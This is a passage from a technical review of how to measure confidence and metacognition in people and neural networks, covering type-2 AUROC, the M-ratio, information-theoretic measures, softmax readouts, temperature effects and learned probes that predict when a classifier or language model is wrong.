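| Type-2 AUROC, ratio | −0.39 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Type-2 AUROC, difference | −0.49 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
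| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| M-diff | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Gamma, ratio | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The first two columns give effects in standard deviations. Type-2 AUROC was more than two standard deviations higher on easier tasks. Dividing by the predicted area removed most of this effect but overcorrected, so scores were slightly lower on easier tasks. The M-ratio overcorrected less. All five difference measures overcorrected significantly in all three datasets used for this test, and Rahnev advises against using them to correct for performance.

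When Rahnev shifted the ratings towards high confidence, the corrected versions of Type-2 AUROC changed less than the M-ratio. So the choice between the M-ratio and the area ratio depends partly on whether the groups being compared differ more in accuracy or in how readily they report high confidence.

The evidence on response bias is weak. It comes from ten people who rated confidence on a two-point scale while the experimenters varied the rewards and the frequency of the two stimuli. None of the 17 measures changed significantly, but such a small experiment could easily miss the changes in type-2 AUROC that signal detection theory predicts when the criterion moves.

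### Reliability

Reliability matters when researchers want to compare individuals. Rahnev calculated split-half reliability by correlating scores from odd and even trials. The correlation was at least 0.84 for every measure with sets of 100 trials, but averaged only 0.42 with sets of 50. This jump is suspiciously large, because doubling the trials should raise 0.42 to only about 0.60 under the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard rule for how reliability grows with test length.

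*Measuring metacognitive performance* found much lower reliability across the Confidence Database. The correlation between two halves of a person's data was at most 0.6 for the M-ratio when each half had fewer than 400 trials, and about 0.7 with 400 to 600. (The paper calls this test-retest reliability, although both halves came from the same experiment.) Rahnev attributes the lower values to studies that mixed several conditions. Given the disagreement, Rahnev's suggested minimum of 100 trials per person looks low for comparing individuals. The 400 that Rahnev recommends for that purpose is safer.

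Scores from different days agreed less well. In the one dataset that allowed this comparison, 70 people did 500 trials on each of six days. With 400 trials per day, the agreement was 0.42 for the M-ratio and 0.73 for Type-2 AUROC. The agreement for d′ was 0.84, and Type-2 AUROC may be more stable than the M-ratio only because it depends on d′, so it is not necessarily the better measure of a stable ability.

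### What the M-ratio leaves uncorrected

*Measuring metacognitive performance* also examined whether the M-ratio is independent of d′. If someone's estimated d′ is too high by chance, their M-ratio will be too low, because d′ is its denominator. To keep this from biasing the comparison, the paper calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half.

The M-ratio still fell by 0.08 for each unit of d′. Going from a d′ of 1 to a d′ of 3 would lower it by about 0.16, compared with a typical value of 0.8. M-diff fell by 0.17 per unit, and the M-ratio from the hierarchical Bayesian fit fell by 0.19. The hierarchical fit produces fewer extreme values, but in these data it did not correct better for performance. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the linear trend, although a weak negative rank correlation remained among all participants pooled across studies.

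M-diff fails to correct for task performance. If someone rates confidence at random, meta-d′ is 0 and M-diff is −d′, so the score gets worse as the person gets better at the Type 1 task. The M-ratio stays at 0 in this case, and at 1 for an ideal observer. Between these extremes, in the paper's simulations with noisy confidence ratings, the M-ratio rose with d′ at low values and fell slightly once d′ passed about 2.

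Some of the relationship in the real data could be genuine, for example if people who put more effort into the Type 1 task have less left for judging their own answers. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default measure for two-choice tasks, preferably with a single level of difficulty and a d′ above 1, because none of the alternatives was clearly better overall.

These tests provide little evidence about very accurate classifiers. Rahnev excluded people with accuracy above 95% because their scores can be unstable, and many neural networks are more accurate than that. More data can help. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* used twice as many trials for its easiest task, where d′ was above 3, as for the other two, after simulations to check how many were needed.

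### Why meta-d′ does not work for open-ended answers

All these corrections need d′, a measure of how well an observer separates two kinds of stimulus. A classifier with a thousand classes has no single d′, and neither does a language model that answers questions in its own words. One can still calculate their Type-2 AUROC, but signal detection theory for two-way tasks does not predict its value.

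One possible solution is to treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of stimulus, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* points out that the M-ratio then comes out near 1 whatever the quality of the confidence. This problem is more basic than the one raised in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, which mentions the approach as a practical option but warns that it may violate the method's assumptions.

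To see why, suppose that confidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another for errors, with equal widths and means 1.4 standard deviations apart. The relabelled task needs a Type 1 decision, so confidence above some point counts as the response "correct" and confidence below it as "incorrect". The hit and false alarm rates for these responses give a d′ of 1.4. The finer levels of confidence on each side of that point serve as the confidence ratings. Since they come from the same two curves, the fitted meta-d′ is also 1.4, and the M-ratio is 1.

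If the curves were only 0.2 standard deviations apart, the Type-2 AUROC would be 0.56 instead of 0.84, but the M-ratio would still be 1. In a real two-way task, d′ comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence in them. Here both come from the confidence, so there is no independent d′ to compare meta-d′ with. The method's assumptions all hold in this example, so a better model of the curves would not solve the problem.

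In practice, the M-ratio differs somewhat from 1 because the curves have different widths. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compared the M-ratios in its own data with the ratio of the two widths and found a rank correlation of 0.95, so the M-ratio was mostly measuring the shape of the curves. An earlier version of the paper used the M-ratio to compare language models, and the later version replaced it with a measure from information theory.

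### Information between confidence and correctness

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes measuring how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. If a share p of the answers is correct, the uncertainty before seeing the rating is the entropy of correctness:

H(correct) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and 0 when all or none are. The remaining uncertainty is the average entropy within the confidence levels, weighted by how often each level occurs. The difference is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which Dayan calls meta-I:

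meta-I = H(correct) − Σ_c P(c) H(correct | c)

Dividing meta-I by H(correct) gives the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses this version.

Dayan works through the data of one person who judged whether striped patterns tilted left or right, with confidence divided into two levels:

| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Entropy (bits) |
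|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 415 | 5 | 98.8% | 0.093 |
| Low | 440 | 138 | 76.1% | 0.793 |
| All | 855 | 143 | 85.7% | 0.593 |

High confidence accounts for 420 of the 998 trials, so the average remaining entropy is 0.421 × 0.093 + 0.579 × 0.793, or 0.498 bits. Meta-I is 0.593 − 0.498, or 0.094 bits when calculated from unrounded values, so confidence removes 16% of the uncertainty. The Type-2 AUROC from the same two confidence levels is 0.73.

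Calculating meta-I requires only a right-or-wrong label and a confidence level for each answer, without d′ or an assumption of normal distributions. Meta-I also reflects finer distinctions in confidence. If a person can reliably tell 80% certainty from 90%, reporting the two separately raises meta-I but normally leaves the M-ratio unchanged.

But dividing by the entropy does not correct for what the evidence allows. An ideal observer in a two-way task would get these results:

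| d′ | Accuracy | Entropy of correctness (bits) | Meta-I (bits) | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.35 | 0.11 | 32% |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly, so their M-ratios are 1, but the share of uncertainty removed increases fivefold as the task gets easier. This measure also makes the person in Dayan's example look poor at judging their own answers. Yet an ideal observer with the same accuracy and no response bias would have a meta-I of about 0.12 bits, and this person's was nearly 80% of that.

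Dayan's second version divides meta-I by the value for an ideal observer with the same d′. It agreed closely with the M-ratio for most people in the experiment. Like the M-ratio, it needs a d′, so it can't be used for open-ended answers.

Dividing by the entropy is more useful when confidence draws on information that was not available for the decision. Dayan simulated an observer with a d′ of 1 whose confidence also used a separate, very reliable signal about the stimulus. Meta-I was 12 times the ideal value for that d′, but this ratio gives little indication of how much uncertainty was left. Dividing by the entropy shows that confidence removed 70% of the uncertainty.

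### What the information measure loses

Meta-I does not depend on the order of the confidence levels, and neither does the resolution term of the Brier score. If the person in Dayan's example had swapped "high" and "low" in every response, meta-I would still be 0.094 bits, but the Type-2 AUROC would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. Anyone reporting meta-I should therefore also check that accuracy rises with confidence.

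Unlike Type-2 AUROC, the information measure divided by entropy also depends on the share of wrong answers. Replacing each error in the example with six copies would leave Type-2 AUROC at 0.73 but raise the share of uncertainty removed from 16% to 22%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* prefers the information measure partly because it adjusts for the share of correct answers, but dividing by the entropy does not make the result independent of that share. In the paper's data, the two measures ranked the four language models identically on both sets of questions.

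Small samples inflate the information estimate, because chance differences in accuracy between confidence levels count as information. With 100 answers and eight confidence levels, confidence unrelated to accuracy would yield about 0.05 bits on average, as much as ideal confidence yields when d′ is 1. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* corrects for this by shuffling the confidence levels among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the average information from the shuffled data. Choosing the boundaries between levels to maximise the information, as Dayan did in the example, also inflates the estimate somewhat.

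Fitousi argues that meta-I does not readily apply to tasks with more than two choices, and proposes replacing it with meta-I′, the information that the stimulus and the confidence rating together provide about the response. The replacement is unnecessary for classifiers, since correctness has two values however many classes there are. It is also seriously flawed, because if someone gives the same confidence rating every time, meta-I′ equals the information that the stimulus alone provides about the response, which is above zero for anyone who can do the task.

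Fitousi's experiments tested a different measure, meta-U, which is the information that confidence provides about the stimulus and response together. Meta-U is zero when confidence never changes, but it can be positive even when confidence is unrelated to correctness, for example if a classifier is always more confident about pictures of cats. Across people, meta-U and two related measures correlated with the M-ratio, with correlations of at least 0.53 in one experiment and 0.68 in the other. Some correlation was inevitable because all the measures were calculated from the same ratings, and Fitousi leaves open how much the information measures depend on Type 1 performance.

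## Softmax scores and learned probes as confidence readouts

The measures described so far take the confidence scores as given, but a neural network has no single confidence score. A confidence readout is any rule that takes a number from a model and uses it as confidence in the model's decision. One network can have dozens of readouts, each with its own Type-2 AUROC on the same set of answers. Some readouts are formulas that use only the logits, and others are small models trained on the network's internal activity to predict which answers are right.

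### Readouts from the logits

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, define the readouts in common use. Four of them matter most here. If class 1 is the class with the highest logit, class 2 the one with the second highest, and so on, they are:

- Maximum softmax probability = p_1
- Softmax margin = p_1 − p_2
- Negative entropy = Σ_i p_i log p_i
- Logit margin = z_1 − z_2

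If a classifier gives logits of 3, 2 and 0.5 for cat, dog and fox, the highest softmax probability is 0.69, the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.44, the negative entropy is −0.77 nats, and the gap between the top two logits is 1. A higher value of any of these scores means more confidence. Negative entropy reaches its maximum of 0 when one class has all the probability.

With two classes, all four readouts depend only on the gap g between the logits. The maximum softmax probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which increases with g. The softmax margin is 2p − 1. The negative entropy is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its slope, log(p/(1 − p)), is positive when p is above one half, as it is for the predicted class. The logit margin is g itself. All four therefore rank examples identically and have the same Type-2 AUROC. (Rounding can create small differences in practice. In 32-bit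 arithmetic, p becomes exactly 1 once g exceeds about 17, so very confident answers tie on the maximum softmax probability and the softmax margin, but not on the logit margin.)

With three or more classes, the readouts can disagree. Suppose a classifier computes logits of 4, 3 and −10 for example X, and 4, 2.6 and 2.6 for example Y:

| Readout | X | Y | More confident about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.731 | 0.670 | X |
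| Softmax margin | 0.462 | 0.505 | Y |
| Negative entropy | −0.58 | −0.86 | X |
| Logit margin | 1.0 | 1.4 | Y |

The predicted class has one strong competitor in X and two weaker ones in Y. The maximum softmax probability depends on all the competitors together, whereas the two margins compare the predicted class with only the strongest. If the classifier is right about X and wrong about Y, the maximum softmax probability ranks this pair correctly and the softmax margin does not. With enough pairs like this, the two readouts have different type-2 AUROCs.

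The remaining readouts can also rank two predictions differently. Softmax values of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 have a higher maximum than 0.60, 0.40 and 0, but a lower negative entropy. Values of 0.62, 0.32 and 0.06 have a larger softmax margin than 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but a smaller logit margin, because the logit margin depends on the ratio of the top two values.

If a network's softmax values were the true probabilities of the classes given the input, the maximum softmax probability would be the best possible confidence, because it would equal the probability that the decision is correct. But a trained network's softmax values may not be true probabilities, so which readout works best has to be tested.

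### Why temperature can change the ranking

Dividing every logit by the same temperature T keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class never changes. It can still change which of two examples has more confidence. To see why, let g_j be the gap between the highest logit and the logit of class j. The maximum softmax probability is then

p_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j / T))

where the sum runs over all the classes except the predicted one. With two classes, the sum has a single term. An example with a larger gap has a higher p_1 at every temperature, so the ranking stays the same. With three or more classes, temperature changes how much each gap contributes to the sum. Here are the maximum softmax probabilities for X and Y:

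| Temperature | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

X's gaps are 1 and 14, and Y's are both 1.4. The gap of 14 contributes almost nothing, so the two examples have equal confidence when exp(−1/T) = 2 exp(−1.4/T), or T = 0.4/log 2 ≈ 0.58. The classifier is more confident about X above this temperature and about Y below it.

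At very low temperatures, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. At very high temperatures, exp(−g_j/T) is close to 1 − g_j/T, so the ranking follows the average gap. The logit margin keeps the same ranking at every temperature, because dividing the logits by T divides every margin by T. The softmax margin's ranking can change with temperature, and *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measures how this affects its Type-2 AUROC, in experiments covered in the case study below.

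Temperature scaling can change the ranking of confidence scores when there are more than two classes, but not when there are only two. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) state in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that it does not affect the ranking, although most of their experiments used ten or more classes. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), repeats the claim.

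Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, derive the condition for two examples to swap places and illustrate it with three classes. They argue that swaps must be rare because two examples have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but this does not follow. X and Y are tied only at a temperature of about 0.58, yet any change from above that value to below it swaps them. The number of pairs that swap depends on the network. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the ranking about as good as before.

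### How much the choice of formula matters

Cattelan and Silva measured the effect on 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They chose settings such as the temperature on 5,000 images, tested on another 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits. For their main measure, they removed a classifier's least confident answers and computed the error rate among the rest. They averaged this rate over all possible numbers of remaining answers, then rescaled it so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and random confidence scores 1.

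These are their results for two of the classifiers. The last column uses the temperature that gave the best ranking on the 5,000 images:

| Classifier | Readout | Temperature 1 | Chosen temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.196 |
| | Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.196 |
| | Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 |
| | Logit margin | 0.194 | – |
| VGG16 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.184 | 0.184 |
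| | Softmax margin | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| | Negative entropy | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| | Logit margin | 0.205 | – |

Galil and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, and EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest Type-2 AUROC of all the classifiers in their study. The table shows that the readout caused the low value, because the same network, making the same decisions, has a much higher Type-2 AUROC with the logit margin or a different temperature. For VGG16, however, no readout did noticeably better than the maximum softmax probability.

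Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved considerably with a better readout. Cattelan and Silva suggest that these networks give too much probability to unlikely classes, perhaps because of training methods that discourage a network from putting all its probability on one class. Small amounts spread over hundreds of wrong classes together lower the maximum softmax probability, but the logit margin ignores every wrong class except the highest-scoring one. A low softmax temperature has a similar effect.

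The temperature that gives the best calibration may not give the best ranking. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing the temperature by the usual calibration method lowered the score for the maximum softmax probability to 0.351, while choosing it for ranking lowered the score to 0.196 (lower is better).

Comparisons between networks are therefore hard to interpret when they use a softmax readout without controlling the scale of the logits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that rescaling the logits can make a softmax readout look better or worse without changing any predictions. A fair comparison should either include the logit margin, which has no temperature to set, or choose every network's temperature in the same way on separate data.

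### How to build a learned probe

Before a network computes its logits, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, or hidden states in a language model. A learned probe is a small model that uses these numbers to predict whether the network's answer is correct. The network stays fixed, so the probe cannot change its answers.

To build one, researchers run the network on examples with known answers. For each example they record the activations h at some layer, and whether the answer was correct. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

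confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the recorded pattern of correct and wrong answers as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Training and evaluating a probe requires three separate sets of data. The network makes fewer errors on its own training examples because it has already adjusted to them, and its activations on them may differ from those on new examples. The probe should therefore learn from examples that the network did not train on. The Type-2 AUROC must be computed on a third set, which neither the network nor the probe has used.

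In a typical example, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) trained probes on 1,600 arithmetic problems that a language model had answered correctly and 400 that it had answered incorrectly. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model started to answer. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the problems takes a turn as test data, selected the layer and the penalty. The better of two probes had an AUROC of 0.93, which is probably slightly too high because it comes from the same cross-validation that selected the layer.

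A linear probe cannot always reproduce simple readouts such as the logit margin. For example, a two-class network might have a single number x as its last activation and answer "signal" when x is positive and "noise" when it is negative. Its logit margin depends on how far x is from zero in either direction. But a linear probe can only compute wx + b, so it ranks every "signal" answer above every "noise" answer, or the reverse. If the two classes are mirror images about zero, the probe's type-2 AUROC is 0.5, even if the logit margin separates correct answers from errors well. Using a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can fix this, as can giving the linear probe the softmax margin as an extra input.

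When a linear probe predicts correctness, some direction in the activations must already vary with correctness. Such directions seem to be common in language models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

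### ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues' ConfidNet is an influential early example of a learned readout for image classifiers. It predicts the softmax value of the true class, which they call the true class probability, rather than whether the answer is right or wrong. The true class probability equals the maximum softmax probability when the classifier is right and is lower when it is wrong.

A true class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the classifier is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong, because some other class must then have more than 1/K. Values in between can occur with right or wrong predictions, although on CIFAR-10 the overlap was very small. Calculating the true class probability requires the correct label, so its ability to separate right from wrong predictions is little evidence of how well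 a network can predict it.

ConfidNet takes the activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, passes them through five more layers and produces a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A second stage of training also adjusts a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, while the original classifier still makes the decisions.

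Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with the maximum softmax probability on the same decisions:

| Test set | Type-2 AUROC, maximum softmax probability | Type-2 AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| CamVid (labelling each pixel of road scenes) | 0.844 | 0.850 |

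ConfidNet did better every time, but never by more than 0.007. The gains look larger in the measure the paper emphasises, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors. On CIFAR-10, for example, this rose from 0.454 to 0.499. Later work, including the FD-Shifts benchmark in the next section, has often found the maximum softmax probability hard to beat.

On CIFAR-10, training ConfidNet to predict whether the classifier was right, instead of predicting the true class probability, modestly lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.499 to 0.480. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the true class probability helps because it also indicates how good or bad each prediction was, which is useful when there are few errors to learn from.

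They had few errors to train on because they trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images. They also tried training it on the 10% of images they had held out. Held-out data is a better guide to future errors if there is enough of it, but the results were mixed. For the simple MNIST network, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.573 to 0.334. That network was more than 97% accurate, so the 6,000 held-out images contained fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the area rose slightly, from 0.737 to 0.739. The classifier there made about 2,000 errors on its training images (96% accuracy) and about 1,700 on the held-out ones (66% accuracy).

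### Too few errors and related answers

A linear probe with at least as many input activations as training examples can almost always separate the correct answers from the wrong ones in its training data, even if the labels are random. Hidden states often contain thousands of activations, so only a probe's results on new data can show whether it has learned anything useful.

The number of errors in the test data also affects how precise the estimate is. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, measured how much hidden states add to simple features such as an answer's length and token probabilities. On the first 170 logic questions, adding hidden states raised the area by 0.141, but the test data contained only about 19 wrong answers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 more questions of the same kind, the increase was 0.095,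 with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

Related examples can also leak information from the training data into the test data. If a model answers each question four times and the answers are split at random between training and test sets, most questions will appear in both. A probe can then do well on the test by recognising questions from its training data. Kirin reports that this kind of mistake inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same set prevents the leak. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for hidden states from different points in one piece of reasoning, which are strongly correlated.

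Flawed labels can also inflate a probe's score. In one of Kirin's earlier tests, on school mathematics problems, the probe read each solution up to the point where the correct number first appeared. This was meant to hide the answer, but it made the length of the text depend on whether the solution was correct. Many solutions labelled wrong had also hit the token limit before finishing. When Kirin repeated the test on other problems, 60.6% of solutions counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of those with a readable answer were correct. A probe trained on the original labels could score well partly by predicting which solutions would be long.

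### Probes that learn topic or difficulty

A classifier in an earlier example had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.75 only because its confidence separated the easy half of a test from the hard half. A probe can learn to make the same distinction, and the labelled answers it is trained on indicate which questions are hard.

How well the question alone predicts correctness depends on the test. *HARISSA* (2026) trained a separate text classifier to predict from the question alone whether a language model would answer correctly. The classifier's area was 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A probe with an area of 0.74 on BBH might therefore have learned nothing beyond what is visible in the question, while the same area on MedQA would be much stronger evidence that it had learned something more.

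*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a more specific version of the problem. If a test combines easy questions about events before the end of a model's training data with questions about later events, the model will get most of the earlier ones right and the later ones wrong. A probe can then predict the model's errors just by detecting whether a question mentions a recent year. The paper adds questions about obscure earlier facts that the model still gets wrong. It also trains a second classifier on features of the question, such as its year, subject and length, and counts only the probe's advantage over that classifier as evidence of information inside the model.

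*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews work on predicting whether a language model's reasoning will succeed, including probes with AUROCs above 0.9. It finds that few studies control for the difficulty of the problem, and those that do control for it only partially. Other studies have shown that hidden states contain information about difficulty, so difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for the high AUROCs.

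The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares its probe with three readouts from the model's output: the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, the agreement between several sampled answers, and the probability of "yes" when the model judges a statement. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fits one regression to several such signals, including the answer's log-probability and the model's stated confidence, to see what the activations add. It also fits a baseline to the words and length of the question and answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) sensibly compares its classifier with the strongest baseline that uses no hidden states.

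### A probe that reads unfinished reasoning

Kirin's main experiment tested whether a language model's hidden states before it answers can predict whether the answer will be right. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

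The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of an answer, and the test included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's probabilities for the same tokens. The gap is large, but the baseline is weak. In the sample answer that Kirin prints, the model starts by copying out the facts and rules, and there is little reason to expect its confidence in copying to predict whether its reasoning will succeed.

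Kirin then tested the probe against better baselines on another 1,164 questions, some of which needed longer proofs. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the confidence interval included zero.

The strongest evidence for the probe comes from comparing answers to the same question, as Zhou and colleagues did with certainty scores, because this holds the question's difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 84%, so this is unlikely to be chance. The probe must have picked up something other than the question's difficulty.

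The probe may be detecting something that is visible in the text. Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to predict correctness from the text of the same 48 tokens, and that model did about as well as the probe. It is also unclear how general the result is, because the comparison within questions was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model.

### A trained readout at a new hospital

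A readout that works where researchers trained it may fail elsewhere, because the relation between its inputs and the errors can change. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks to detect signs of disease in chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on new patients from the NIH and on patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding, such as fluid around the lungs, counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per network.

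The simplest readout was the margin, the distance between the network's logit for a finding and the threshold for reporting it. Chapagai and colleagues compared it with logistic regressions that combined up to three inputs:

- the margin
- how closely the network's outputs agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image
- how strongly a heat map of the areas that influenced the decision was concentrated on the chest

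These regressions are not probes of the activations, but they raise the same question of whether a readout fitted to labelled errors does better than a simple formula. Chapagai and colleagues fitted them on half of the NIH test patients and tested them on the other half and at the other hospitals. The main analysis covered only the findings that the network had reported, so every error was a false alarm. The areas for one of the networks, DenseNet-121, were:

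| Hospital | Reported findings | False alarms | Margin alone | Margin and mirror image | All three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 9,296 | 5,908 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Stanford | 480 | 226 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Hanoi | 1,160 | 656 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |

Even at the NIH, the trained readouts were hardly better than the margin, and they were worse in Hanoi, where adding the heat map to the other two inputs lowered the area under the curve by 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.032). For the second network, a vision transformer, the three readouts differed by at most 0.012 at every hospital.

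Including the heat map made the confidence score worse in Hanoi because its relation to errors had reversed. At the NIH, findings with heat maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false alarms after adjusting for the other two inputs, so the regression gave concentration a small negative weight. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated heat maps were more likely to be correct, and concentration alone had a type-2 AUROC of 0.618. The NIH regression therefore lowered confidence in the findings it should have raised it for.

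Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, concentration was close to useless at both hospitals, with a median area of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Heat maps are typically more concentrated for some findings than for others, and the networks reported different findings at each hospital. Concentration therefore partly indicated which finding the network had reported, much as a probe of a language model can detect the topic of a question.

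Refitting the regression with labelled cases from Hanoi gave concentration a positive weight, but the area rose by only 0.009, and the interval included zero. The margin was more dependable, even though Chapagai and colleagues had tuned its thresholds on NIH data. Keeping only the half of the findings with the largest margins reduced the share of false alarms in Hanoi from 57% to 42%.

### What a probe's advantage shows

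When a probe has a larger Type-2 AUROC than the softmax margin on the same decisions, the margin lacks some information about which answers are right. Rabanser and Papernot use this as a test of a classifier's confidence. If no other model can predict the classifier's errors better than its own confidence does, the confidence ranking of its answers is close to the best possible. Finding a better predictor shows that the ranking can be improved, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it is near that limit, because nobody can try every possible model.

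The missing information might come from the labels instead of the activations. A probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, whereas the softmax margin uses no such labels. Suppose a classifier is right in 95% of the cases where it answers "dog" and 70% of those where it answers "fox". Suppose also that both answers are equally common and that its softmax margin is unrelated to its errors. A readout that gives every "dog" more confidence than every "fox" has a type-2 AUROC of 0.72, using only the answer and a record of past mistakes. A fairer comparison would fit a small model to the classifier's answers and softmax values, using the same labels as the probe. The probe would have to outperform that model to provide evidence that the activations contain additional information.

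A probe can detect any pattern in the activations that correlates with correctness, including patterns that have no effect on what the network does next. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answers change as expected.

Kirin tried several ways to use the probe's signal to improve the model's answers, including pushing the hidden states in directions taken from probes, giving more computation to questions that the probe marked as hard, and training a small add-on to respond to such a direction. None of them worked, but these failures apply only to the methods and strengths tried. Kirin did not test whether the model uses the signal by itself. The probe's scores were still useful for filtering answers. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores raised the accuracy of the rest by 4.2 percentage points.

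## Comparing readouts that make different errors

When two readouts score the same decisions, they have the same errors and correct answers to separate, and the one with the larger Type-2 AUROC separates them better. But many methods for improving confidence also change the decisions. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs an input through a network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the softmax values. The average can favour a different class from the one the intact network would choose. Ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks, can also change decisions, and so can any change to the training. Each version then has its own error set, the examples it gets wrong, and its Type-2 AUROC measures how well its confidence separates those errors from its correct answers.

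Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that these areas cannot be compared directly between models. Tests of whether a network recognises unfamiliar inputs avoid the problem, because the experimenter decides which images are unfamiliar, so every network has to separate the same two groups.

### How extra mistakes can raise the area

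Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, gets 900 right and has a Type-2 AUROC of 0.80. A new training method makes it get 50 of those 900 wrong, and it now has less confidence in these 50 answers than in any others. The 50 were originally spread evenly across all levels of confidence, and nothing else changes.

| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 850 |
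| Errors | 100 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The 100 original errors still rank below 80% of the correct answers on average, but the 50 new errors rank below every correct answer. The new area is (100 × 0.80 + 50 × 1)/150, or 0.87. The classifier has become less accurate, and its confidence separates the original errors from correct answers no better than before.

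Conversely, a method that corrected those 50 obvious errors would raise accuracy from 85% to 90% but lower the area from 0.87 to 0.80.

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears. Three methods produce identical confidence scores, but the one that causes extra errors has the highest type-2 AUROC. They also note that the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors, which Corbière and colleagues emphasised for ConfidNet, is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

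### Risk, coverage and AURC

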